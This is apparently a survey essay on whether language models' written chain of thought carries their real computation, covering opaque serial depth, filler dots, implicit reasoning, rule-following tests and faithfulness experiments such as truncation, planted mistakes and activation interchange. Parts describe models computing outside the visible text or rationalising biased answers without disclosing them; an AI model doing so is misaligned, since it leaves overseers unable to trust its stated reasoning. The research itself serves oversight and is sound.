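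The measure depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces a block of text by revising all of it over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque depth is at most 23,571 if a person can interpret the intermediate versions, and 608,016 if not. The bound for the corresponding ordinary model is 21,235. (An automatic calculator produced these figures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator ran about 28% above their hand calculations, which may explain why even the ordinary model is above 17,000.)

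A model with a large opaque depth may not use all of it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines CODI, a model that feeds internal vectors back into itself instead of written words. On problems with two or three steps, the intermediate results appeared in these vectors. On problems with four or more steps, the vectors did not contain all of them, although the model had room for the full chain.

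I think the necessity argument is sound but limited. The theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, so they don't settle whether a given model needs written steps to find the parity of 50 bits. We also rarely know how many serial steps a task needs. People compute parity one bit at a time, and if nobody had thought of combining bits in pairs, we might easily conclude that the task is serial.

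Even when the argument applies, it only requires *some* state to pass through the text. A model working on 1,000 bits could write down a parity after every hundred and do the rest inside the network. The written state can also mean something other than what it appears to, as with the program that added ten to every number it wrote. Sheffield and colleagues count a garbled chain of thought as interpretable if the model's tokens got their meanings from ordinary training on text, so that developers can calculate opaque depth before training a model. A low opaque depth therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the working.

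### Dots in place of steps

Written steps can help in ways other than carrying state, since replacing them with dots doesn't always remove the benefit. Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). One of their tasks was to say whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, in arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. A list of twelve numbers contains 220 sets of three, and no check depends on the result of another. Small transformers that they trained on the task could solve it with a row of dots before the answer, but not without one.

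The dots are the same for every problem, so they can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. They add more positions at which the network can work in parallel. The longest chain of operations stays the same length, so the finding is compatible with the necessity argument. But it does show that an improvement from extra tokens is not evidence that the model used their content.

The small models learned to use the dots only when their training also included written working that split the task into independent parts. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler, though Pfau and colleagues warned that this might not hold for larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do benefit from filler without any special training. On short systems of equations,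 filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains on other tasks were smaller. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

One of the systems includes ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79, which gives the successive values 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. Brauer and colleagues translated the network's internal state at each layer and position into the token it most resembled. Without filler, the values all appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots as filler, the values kept the same order by layer but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote its working in words, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The dots seem to give a single pass more room, but they don't turn the computation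 into a hidden version of the written derivation.

The model also uses what it stores at the dots. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same arithmetic but a different middle value (81 in the example), and copied the results stored at 100 dots from one run into the other. The answer to the question the results came from typically rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases, so the copied values influenced the result but usually didn't determine it.

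### Taking the steps away

Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a model that multiplied by writing out its working. They removed the working a few tokens at a time, from the beginning, and continued training after each cut until only the question and answer were left. GPT-2 Small, an old 12-layer model, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy. It couldn't get beyond four digits with ordinary training on questions and answers.

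This is consistent with the depth limit because the theorems don't put multiplication out of reach. Given enough precision, circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length. The model still writes the answer one digit at a time, starting with the ones, so an 18-digit product takes 18 passes. This kind of training teaches the model to fit more of the procedure into its existing depth and, as Sheffield and colleagues note, adds no opaque depth.

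*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues, 2025) examined a two-layer model that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers by the same method. Each digit of a product depends on several pairs of digits. The hundreds digit, for example, needs ones times hundreds, tens times tens and hundreds times ones, plus any carry. The model's attention computed products of pairs and stored them at earlier positions, then retrieved the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. The model still used the partial products of long multiplication, but it no longer wrote them out in sequence.

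A model with ordinary training never formed these long-range connections. Bai and colleagues got a model to form them without written steps by also training it to predict a running sum internally. Since this network was the same size and could do the task, the obstacle was in the training.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that the distances between digits that depend on each other are long only because we write numbers in a line. Wei laid out the products of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to apply one local rule repeatedly. After training on numbers of up to 6 bits, the network correctly multiplied every test pair up to 4,096 bits, the longest of which took 4,106 repetitions. A transformer on the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when it had to repeat it.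 Extra serial steps are therefore useful only if the model can reliably carry out each one on the results of earlier steps.

### How many steps fit in one pass

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, couldn't combine two of them without writing anything down, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. These models correctly answered about half of the questions that required following one link and then recalling a birth year, and they lost most of this ability when 500 tokens of background text came first.

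Even with dozens of layers, a model sometimes fails to complete two steps of reasoning in a single pass. One reason, according to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), is that the model finds the first fact too late. If it identifies the singer of a song only in the upper layers, it has already passed the layers that could have recalled the singer's mother. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Biran and others copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Writing the singer's name would have much the same effect, because the model then takes the name as input at the first layer.

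*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured longer chains. Each model was given a graph with several equally long branches running out from a centre, and had to name the first node on a branch given its last node. The branches all look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the path back from the end, and the length of the branches sets the number of steps. A model counted as capable of a given depth if it did detectably better than chance.

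An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on correct answers alone handled three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled five after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 handled seven with its hidden reasoning switched off and examples in the prompt. The number of layers doesn't explain these limits. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help, and the best fine-tuned models handled up to eight steps in tests after training on five. Other researchers had already trained small transformers to handle at least 15 steps by mixing easy and hard problems.

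The models lacked a way to discover the procedure, because training on final answers rewards them only when every step is right. With Deng and colleagues' method of gradually removing written steps, the small transformer reached six steps on graphs with two branches. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards, the models solved graphs that needed 20 steps, the most the team tried, after only 20 training updates. Written steps help here by giving training a target for every step, a benefit that the depth theorems do not cover.

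## Does the model follow the rule it was given or one it already knew?

A language model given three worked sums in its prompt has already been trained on many examples of addition. When it writes out a new sum column by column, it may be applying the carry rule from the prompt, or it may be copying only the layout and working out the digits and carries as it learned to in training. Both produce the same text for ordinary addition, so the outputs differ only when the rule in the prompt is unfamiliar or wrong.

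If the model copies only the layout of the steps it is given, writing them out will work for school arithmetic but fail to teach the model a new procedure.

### Errors planted in the worked examples

Zhou and colleagues made two checks on their algorithmic prompt for addition. They first compared the model's answers with its working, and found that whenever the final answer was right, every step before it was right too. If the model had been getting its answers by a method other than the written steps, you might expect a few right answers to come with faulty working.

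But a model that ignored the rule in the prompt could easily pass this check. If it already knows that 8 and 7 make 15 and that the 1 carries, it will write correct steps and reach a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues sorted the model's errors by type and found that it had added the two digits and the carry correctly every time. A model would know one-digit sums like these without help from the prompt.

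The second check was to put errors into the examples. In the original prompt, the working for the ones column of 128+367 contains 8+7+0=15. The altered prompt has 8+6+0=15 instead, but keeps everything else the same, including the line just before, which correctly gives the digit as 7, and the final answer of 495. Accuracy on new sums fell only slightly when a minority of the steps contained an error like this, but dropped almost to zero when every step did.

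This is stronger evidence because the two explanations now predict different results. A model that took only the layout from the prompt would still add correctly, since what it learned in training hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier experiments with looser prompts in which shuffling the answers in the examples, or putting wrong patterns into a chain of thought, made little difference. But with the algorithmic prompt, the arithmetic in the examples clearly mattered.

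What the model did instead is less clear. A score near zero shows that it stopped adding correctly, but doesn't show that it carried out a wrong rule correctly. The altered examples don't define a single wrong rule, because 8+6+0 isn't 15. At least three interpretations are possible, and they lead to different answers for 36+59.

| What the model might take from the altered examples | Working for 36+59 | Answer |
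|---|---|---|
| Lower the second digit by one, then add correctly | 6+8+0=14, 3+4+1=8 | 84 |
| Keep the real digits, but make each total one too high | 6+9+0=16, 3+5+1=10 | 106 |
| Write the lowered digit, but give the total for the real ones | 6+8+0=15, 3+4+1=9 | 95 |

The third reading matches the examples most closely, and it gives the right answer. A model that reproduced the altered working perfectly would therefore have scored 100%, so this model can't have been doing that. It may have followed one of the other two rules consistently, or its working may have become muddled. Zhou and colleagues report how often the answers were right, which can't distinguish these possibilities. Distinguishing them would require examples that fit only one wrong rule, and a count of how many answers match that rule's result.

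Zhou and colleagues' result supports the claim that the model depends on the arithmetic in the examples and doesn't simply override it with what it learned in training. This is weaker than their conclusion that the model follows the algorithm as the prompt specifies it.

### Sums with no close neighbours

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tested what a model relies on by removing examples from its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and output only the answer. After training on a random 70% of the 10,000 possible sums, the model got all the others right.

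Hu and colleagues then trained the model on everything except the 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. This left more than 95% of the sums, so a model that could learn the rule should have learned it. The model got the missing sums right near the edges of the region, where it had seen similar sums in training, but wrong in the middle. When they shrank the region to about half its width, so that every missing sum was close to one in the training data, the errors disappeared. They call this case-based reasoning, meaning that the model relies on similar cases instead of a general rule.

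They repeated the test with the scratchpad of Nye and colleagues. Accuracy on the missing region rose a lot, and the remaining errors followed a pattern. The model could add 42 and 43, for example, but almost always failed on 47+48, which requires 4+4 plus a carry of 1 in the tens column. Every sum with a 4 in both tens places was in the missing region, so the model could have seen 4+4 only in the ones column. That column never receives a carry, so 4+4+1 never appeared in training. The model also failed on 57+58, which requires 5+5+1, a step missing from training for the same reason.

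Hu and colleagues conclude that even a scratchpad can't teach a transformer to reason by rules. I would not go that far, because their own definition lets a rule-follower rely on memorised facts if they are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them all. Long addition needs only two hundred such facts, and this training set happened to leave some out. The model could therefore be following the procedure but failing on 47+48 and 57+58 because it is missing some of the facts needed for single steps.

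The result is also less clear for a larger, pretrained model. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on addition in base nine, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, and found no obvious drop in accuracy on the problems left out of training. They accept that this gives no evidence of case-based reasoning, but add that the model may have relied on some other set of examples. Its accuracy fell from 92% on four-digit numbers to 51% on six-digit numbers, so it had not learned a rule it could apply at any length.

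### A program in the input

Hu and colleagues compare training on scratchpads to teaching children addition through examples without giving the reasons for each step. In the line 7+6+0=3, for instance, the model has to learn from examples that the 0 is the carry from the previous column. Their alternative, rule-following fine-tuning, uses an input that contains both the addition problem and a short Python program for adding two numbers column by column. At each step of the target text, the model quotes the line of the program it is about to apply, such as `total=digit1+digit2+carry`, and writes out the new values of the variables.

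The models were trained this way on numbers of one to five digits and tested on longer ones. Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% after scratchpad training. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to reach more than 95% on twelve-digit sums. When the models failed, they had still chosen the right line of the program at every step, but had sometimes made mistakes in basic operations. For example, when asked to remove the last item from the list [9,0,7,6,9,3,7], a model might remove two.

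An old method may also interfere with learning a new one. GPT-3.5 added less accurately after training on 100 scratchpad examples than after training on 100 examples with only the answers. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-3.5 already had its own way of adding. A direct answer starts with the highest digit, whereas the scratchpad starts with the ones, so a little training may have disrupted the old method without establishing the new one. With 5,000 scratchpad examples, the model did much better.

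All these test sums follow the ordinary rule for addition, which GPT-3.5 already knew to some extent, since it could answer 46.2% of fifteen-digit sums directly. The results therefore show that quoting a program line by line makes a model add more reliably, but we can't tell from them what it would do if someone changed one of the lines.

### Carrying at nine

Arithmetic in another base makes this kind of change. In base nine, you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten, and the rest of long addition stays the same. For 36+58, the ones column adds up to fourteen, which is one nine and five left over, so you write 5 and carry 1. The tens column then adds up to nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and the answer is 105. A model that uses the more familiar base-ten rule will answer 94.

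Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this idea to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2, all models from early 2023. They took eleven tasks that such models could do reasonably well and changed a rule in each. In one, Python lists counted from 1 instead of 0. In another, the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting positions. The arithmetic task was to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16.

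A model might fail such a test because it misses the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question that depends on the same change. For base nine, they asked which number follows 38, where the correct answer is 40. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the standard ones. In the most extreme cases, a model's accuracy on addition dropped from nearly perfect in base ten to nearly zero in another base.

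All four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Programmers often use 8 and 16, so those bases probably appear far more in training text. If the models had been adapting the base-ten procedure, 9 and 11 might have been easier, since they are closer to ten. Worked examples helped GPT-4, but even with sixteen in the prompt, it remained clearly worse in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base ten.

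Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an altered task may be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be slightly longer. They also don't claim that the models were only reciting. Accuracy on most altered tasks was better than chance, and the models that did best on the standard tasks usually did best on the altered ones too, which suggests that some of the skill carried over. Later models have replaced all four models, so the size of the gap doesn't show what models can do now.

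In the main tests, the prompt named the base but not the procedure. Hu and colleagues spelled the procedure out. They gave GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, five worked examples in their rule-following format, and compared this with answer-only and scratchpad examples. In base ten, the rule-following prompt did worse than the answer-only prompt. In base nine, the rule-following prompt still worked well, while accuracy with the other two dropped sharply.

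The base-nine test complements the planted errors because its unfamiliar rule is consistent and the score measures whether the model carried it out. A model that added in base ten out of habit would get the wrong answer whenever a column came to nine or more, so GPT-3.5 could apparently follow a stated rule in place of the one it knew better. This is still a modest test of following an arbitrary procedure, because base nine is not new and its rule differs from the familiar one in a single number.

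The rule also had to be stated explicitly. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten base-nine sums with scratchpad working and asked it to solve an eleventh. Five of the examples differed from the test sum in only one digit, and the other five were random. Removing similar examples lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones, although all ten showed the same procedure. The team studied only fourteen test sums, chosen because the examples had greatly helped the model solve them. For those sums at least, the model seems to have relied on the most similar examples instead of inferring the rule behind all ten.

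### Wrong guidance

Bad instructions can do harm when a model follows them instead of falling back on what it already knows. *AlgoPilot* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in a system that divides the work between several language models. One reads a problem and chooses a method, such as reasoning in words, writing a program or using planning software. A second may then write guidance on how to apply the method. A third, the open model Qwen3-8B, carries out the method.

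The guidance for a programming problem includes the core idea, the steps of the algorithm and the bugs to avoid. Sometimes the guidance is wrong because, for example, it might leave out a constraint or give an incorrect formula for getting from one value to the next. Hao and colleagues report that the execution model then often followed the guidance faithfully and produced a consistently wrong solution.

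They don't say how often this happened, and they didn't plant any errors to test it. They cite success rates of 91.2% for programs written without guidance and 69.3% for programs written with it. But the system decides which problems get guidance, so these figures cover different problems, and the guided ones may well have been harder.

In a more informative comparison, Hao and colleagues took the problems that the system had chosen to solve with guidance and ran each one three times with it and three times without. The model succeeded more often without guidance on 14% of the programming problems and 21% of those it reasoned through in words. With so few runs, chance could account for some of this. Wrong solutions may also match wrong guidance because the two models made the same mistake independently, since the one that writes the guidance is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B.

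Written guidance also helped most where the model had no good method of its own, much as with base ten and base nine. On planning problems, Qwen3-8B has to describe the possible actions and the goal in a formal language, and planning software then uses that description to search for a plan. With the method already chosen, the model solved 25.6% of these problems without guidance and 91.5% with it. Where the system had chosen to use guidance on a planning problem, running without it was never better.

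## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model can apply the right rule in every line it writes and still not use those lines to get its answer. The finished trace won't show this, because a correct answer matches a correct trace whether or not the model used the trace to get it. Researchers therefore have to interfere with the trace while the model is working and see whether the answer changes.

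Long addition computes 368+257 in three steps: 8+7=15, write 5, carry 1; 6+5+1=12, write 2, carry 1; and 3+2+1=6. The answer is 625. The table lists four ways of interfering with these steps, from least to most strict, and what should happen in each case if the written steps are the state of the algorithm.

| Test | What the researcher does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stops the working after the ones column and asks for the answer | The model has to do the other columns without writing them, and makes more errors the more columns are missing |
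| Planted mistake | Changes the first step to 8+7=14 and lets the model continue | The answer changes |
| Replacement | Changes the first carry from 1 to 0 and lets the model continue | The next step is 6+5+0=11, and the answer is 615 |
| Interchange | Leaves the carry of 1 on the page, but overwrites the activations there with those from a sum whose ones column carries 0 | The answer is again 615 |

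Planting a mistake and replacing a value can involve the same kind of edit, but they have different standards for success. Any new answer counts as a change after a planted mistake, even if the edit only disrupted the model's computation, while only the answer 615 counts after a replacement.

### Cutting the working short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the truncation and mistake tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model reasoned in its own words, usually for three to six sentences. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer.

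Written reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. How much the reasoning affected the answer also had little to do with whether it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, but truncating it affected the answers more than on any other set except algebra.

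Lanham and colleagues also gave models of various sizes sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits, and compared only the answers each model gave with full working and with none. Larger models more often gave the same answer both ways, and models of any given size did so more often on easier sums. They took this as a sign that the model had in effect settled on an answer before it wrote the working.

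Comparing a model's answers with and without written steps tests whether it needs the steps, not whether it uses them when it has them. A model that can add 264 and 964 in one pass will answer 1228 either way, but when it writes out the steps, it may still copy its answer from the last line.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) raise a similar doubt in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They corrected the measure for models' preferences for certain answer choices, which made small models look much less unfaithful. The corrected score was closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit). You would expect this if the score mostly reflects how well a model can answer without help.

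Truncation can also measure a partial loss of confidence. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and steps $r_1$ to $r_n$, *LIFT* (2025) defines the effect of removing step $i$ and everything after it as

$$\log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

A value near zero means that the question and the earlier steps already determine the answer. In 368+257, removing only the hundreds column would probably have little effect, because 3+2+1 is easy to do in one pass. The model might still rely on that column when it is there. Truncation has the advantage of leaving no false or out-of-place steps that could themselves disturb the model.

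### Planting a mistake

For the mistake test, Lanham and colleagues had another language model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%. The original model then calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

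In this case, the model used the altered sentence. The eight sets of questions ranked in nearly the same order as with truncation. Planted mistakes changed the answers most on algebra and logic, and least on easy science questions. The researchers judged at least 80% of the planted mistakes plausible, but poor edits among the rest may explain some of the unchanged answers.

More structured reasoning appears to have a stronger effect on the answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), models split questions into smaller ones and answered those first. Corrupting this reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did.

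Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at where in the text an error matters most. They corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the next best one. A score of 100 means the preference disappeared. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples each of school arithmetic, short logical deductions and matching brackets.

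On arithmetic, corrupting a step reduced the preference by about 96% for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and by 61.5% for Gemma-2-9B. On the deductions, the scores were 20.6 for Llama, 84.3 for DeepSeek and −52.5 for Gemma. Gemma's negative score means that an error in the working made it more confident in the right answer, even though it got 99% of these problems right. The text therefore affected Gemma, but if it had served as the state of the deduction, an error should have made Gemma less confident.

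Ye and colleagues report that corruption does the most damage 70–85% of the way through the text, and that later steps contribute little or even interfere. The evidence that this pattern is general is weaker than their report suggests. On the deductions, corruption did the most damage at the last of the 16 steps for both Llama and DeepSeek, so there were no later steps where the effect could decline. The test also introduces an error and truncates the text at the same time. As they acknowledge, a low score could mean that the model ignores the corrupted step, or that the steps before it were already enough.

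### Replacing one value with another

A replacement test avoids some of this ambiguity because it predicts a particular answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports such a test on two tasks. When the researchers replaced an intermediate value, the later steps and the final answer usually changed to match. Replacing a written carry in long addition should have the same effect if the model uses it.

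Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, got much less consistent results from twelve models. In their four tasks, a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer, so every edit to that text implies exactly one correct answer. In the task closest to a scratchpad, the model wrote the values of the variables in a CruxEval function line by line, then gave the function's output.

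One function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as `y` and returns `y` times 2. With an input of 3, the trace should contain `y = 4`, and the output should be 8. If the researchers change the trace to `y = 7`, the output should become 14. When a model's own trace was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one instead. The table shows how often the output matched the trace before and after these changes.

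| Model | Matches its own trace | Matches the changed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 74% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 60% | 47% |

The largest Qwen model looks the most reliable only when its trace is left unchanged. Somov and colleagues conclude that strong code models work out the output from the function itself. This seems likely because the traces had only 3 to 15 steps, and according to the necessity argument, a model doesn't need to depend on its written steps when one pass is enough.

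On another task, the same Qwen model marked a chemistry answer against a checklist and counted the ticks to get a score. Its score matched the checklist 83% of the time both before and after the changes. Models rarely got the right score without filling in the checklist, so they were less able to score the answer another way.

Telling a model to trust the trace over everything else had little effect on the Python task. For Qwen-3 8B, the share of cases in which the output matched the trace both before and after the trace was changed stayed at 30%. Further training on examples of following the changed trace raised it to 37%.

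Somov and colleagues also had the models pass the trace to a separate program that computed the answer. This nearly removed the difference between original and changed traces. But in this setup, the model only has to copy the trace correctly, and the program makes the answer depend on it, so the result doesn't show that models can compute from a changed trace themselves.

### When the model repairs the error

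A model that answers 8 after the change to y = 7 has given the correct output for the function. The input of 3 and the instruction to add 1 are still in the text, so a careful person checking the trace would make the same correction. But a computer running the program with 7 stored in `y` would return 14.

A repair shows that the model has another way to reach the answer. It doesn't show that the model used it before the edit, because both ways lead to 8 with the original trace. This limits what we can conclude from the low scores in the table. The largest Qwen model can evidently do without its trace, but it may still have used the trace when it contained no errors.

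How the model makes the repair also matters. If it writes "`y` should be 4" and continues from there, the later steps still depend on the text, but the model has added a check that the stated algorithm doesn't include. If it gives 8 without writing a correction, the answer has come from outside the written state. Somov and colleagues required the answer immediately after the trace, so a model that detected the error could not correct it in writing.

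Lanham and colleagues let their model continue reasoning after a planted mistake, but measured only whether the final answer changed. An unchanged answer could mean that the model openly corrected the mistake or that it ignored the reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that a study by Gao also found that conclusions often stayed the same when the reasoning was disrupted.

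One way to prevent repairs is to delete the text that makes them possible. The dynamic scratchpad of Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, for example, deletes each old state.

### Changing the activations instead of the text

A model can see an edit to the text. To avoid this, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used an interchange intervention, which leaves the words unchanged. Each problem was a chain of two to six lookups in a list of facts about invented words. For example, the list might state that the teacher of Dax is Grunkum and that the neighbour of Grunkum is Wopsil. When asked for the neighbour of Dax's teacher, the model writes "Grunkum" as step 1, then answers "Wopsil".

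For every step, the researchers made a second version of the prompt in which one changed fact led to a different word. In this example, the teacher of Dax might now be Fesk. The original list also gives the neighbour of Fesk, say Talin, so the changed step implies a definite answer that the model can look up. The test then has three stages:

1. Run the model on the changed prompt, and record the activations in one layer at the place where it writes "Fesk".
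2. Run it on the original prompt until it has written "Grunkum", and overwrite the activations there with the recorded ones.
3. Let the model continue with "Grunkum" still on the page, and count a success only if it answers "Talin".

In Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, this worked for 76.9% of 851 steps when they replaced the activations at layer 8. When they put the same activations at a random place outside the step, the answer changed to the predicted one in 11.3% of cases. To get an upper limit, they changed the activations at the original fact in the prompt and had the model write all its steps again. This gave the predicted answer 83% of the time, so changing the written step had about 93% as much effect. (The paper gives 96%.)

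Other checks support the result. Changing the activations after the model had given its answer never changed the answer. Substituting activations for a word from an unrelated problem made the model give that word in only 1–15% of cases. The replacements worked in the early and middle layers but had no effect by layer 20 of 36, so later tokens seem to get the content of a step from the lower part of the network.

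Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran an ordinary replacement test on the same problems, changing "Grunkum" to "Fesk" in the text. The model gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. Among the steps in both tests, 111 changed the answer only when the researchers edited the text, and 14 only when they replaced the activations. The difference between the two tests was 20.2 percentage points on two-step chains and 6.6 points on six-step chains.

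Replacing activations worked for 54.8% of steps in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, falling from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step chains. Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. Editing the text worked 67.6% of the time for the smaller model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane think its written steps become mere narration as problems get harder. But the score could also fall because a weak model uses the changed step and then gets a later lookup wrong.

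This short preprint covers two models from one family, and its task, looking up invented words, is much simpler than running a program. The researchers also kept only runs with the right answer and the exact format. That left 224 of 250 runs for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one, so the smaller model's results describe fewer than half of its attempts.

### Does editing the text overstate the dependence?

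Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the answer does depend on the written steps, but they object that after an edit, the model may simply be rereading the altered transcript. A model that rereads the text and continues from it is using the text as memory. In the same way, if you leave a sum on paper, someone changes a carry from 1 to 0, and you continue from the 0, you are using the paper as memory.

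Replacing activations may score lower partly because it doesn't fully remove the old word. Overwriting layer 8 leaves "Grunkum" in the text, and the activations in the layers below still represent it. Later tokens can therefore get the old word from the lower layers and the new one from the higher layers, whereas editing the text replaces the word at every layer.

The substituted activations come from a run on a different prompt, and they may also carry more than the new word, because activations at a word can include results that the model has computed but not written. A successful interchange could therefore transfer some of these unwritten results, whereas a text edit changes only what a reader can see.

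The text edit leaves activations from before the edited word unchanged, so the model can still use anything it had already worked out from the prompt. The edit is therefore not easier to pass on the grounds that it removes other sources of the answer. If the model still answers "Talin", the written word has overridden what the model had worked out earlier, as in the interchange test.

The two tests therefore measure different things. Editing the text tests whether the model continues from the written steps, which is the claim about causal use of the trace. Replacing activations tests whether the network's representation of a step, at a particular place and layer, carries the step's content forward. This helps explain how a step works internally, but a lower score there doesn't make 88.2% an overestimate of causal use. More importantly, the 88.2% means that roughly one edit in eight failed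 to produce the answer it implied.

### Solutions inside the network

Other studies have looked in the activations for the content of written steps, without predicting an answer for each one. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found that models worked out multi-step arithmetic progressively as they wrote. We would expect this if models use each written result to compute the next.

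Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied a model of half a billion parameters on 32 simple word problems. At each token of the written reasoning, they took the outputs of attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) and inserted them into a run in which the model answered directly. Inserting the output of a single head had little effect, but inserting many together moved the model's prediction towards the one it made after reasoning.

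Switching off one set of these heads lowered accuracy with written reasoning from 65.6% to 0%, while switching off a random set lowered it to 37.5%. But switching off the first set also lowered accuracy on bare equations from 34.4% to 9.4%, so those heads do more than support written reasoning. The experiment identifies parts of the network that the model needs, but it doesn't show that any particular step determined the answer.

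Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) make a stronger claim in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They copied activations from single tokens of written working on school arithmetic problems into a prompt that asked the same model for the answer alone. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 8.7% of the problems when it answered directly, but at least one such copy led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including most of those the model had got wrong with written working.

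However, they tried every token of the working at about half of the layers, so each problem had many chances for a copy to work. In any one layer, no more than about a third of the copies worked. The copied activations also often made Llama write out its working despite the instruction not to. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full working and 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Tokens from the first quarter of the original working were the most effective.

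So some copies may have worked by getting the model to reason in writing again, without containing the solution themselves. When the researchers replaced the successful activations with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% still led to the right answer. Real activations did much better, so they must carry something useful. But even if someone can extract a solution from an activation, the model may not have used it in the original run.

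### Prescribed steps and free reasoning

These tests are easier to interpret when the steps follow a prescribed procedure. In long addition, each carry has a defined effect on the next column, so a model that doesn't use it isn't following the algorithm. Free-form reasoning can include repetitions, comments and steps the answer doesn't need. If removing one sentence doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used it, or another sentence may contain the same information.

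Free-text reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that even on ordinary prompts, models sometimes rationalise a biased answer without mentioning the bias, or take an illogical shortcut. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less often.

A model that leaves something out of its reasoning may still use what it does write. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) studied reasoning that failed to mention a hint in the prompt. They applied several other tests, including replacing all of the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. According to Dura and colleagues' summary, much of the reasoning that looked unfaithful because it omitted the hint passed other tests. The hint could also influence the answer through the written text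 without appearing in it.

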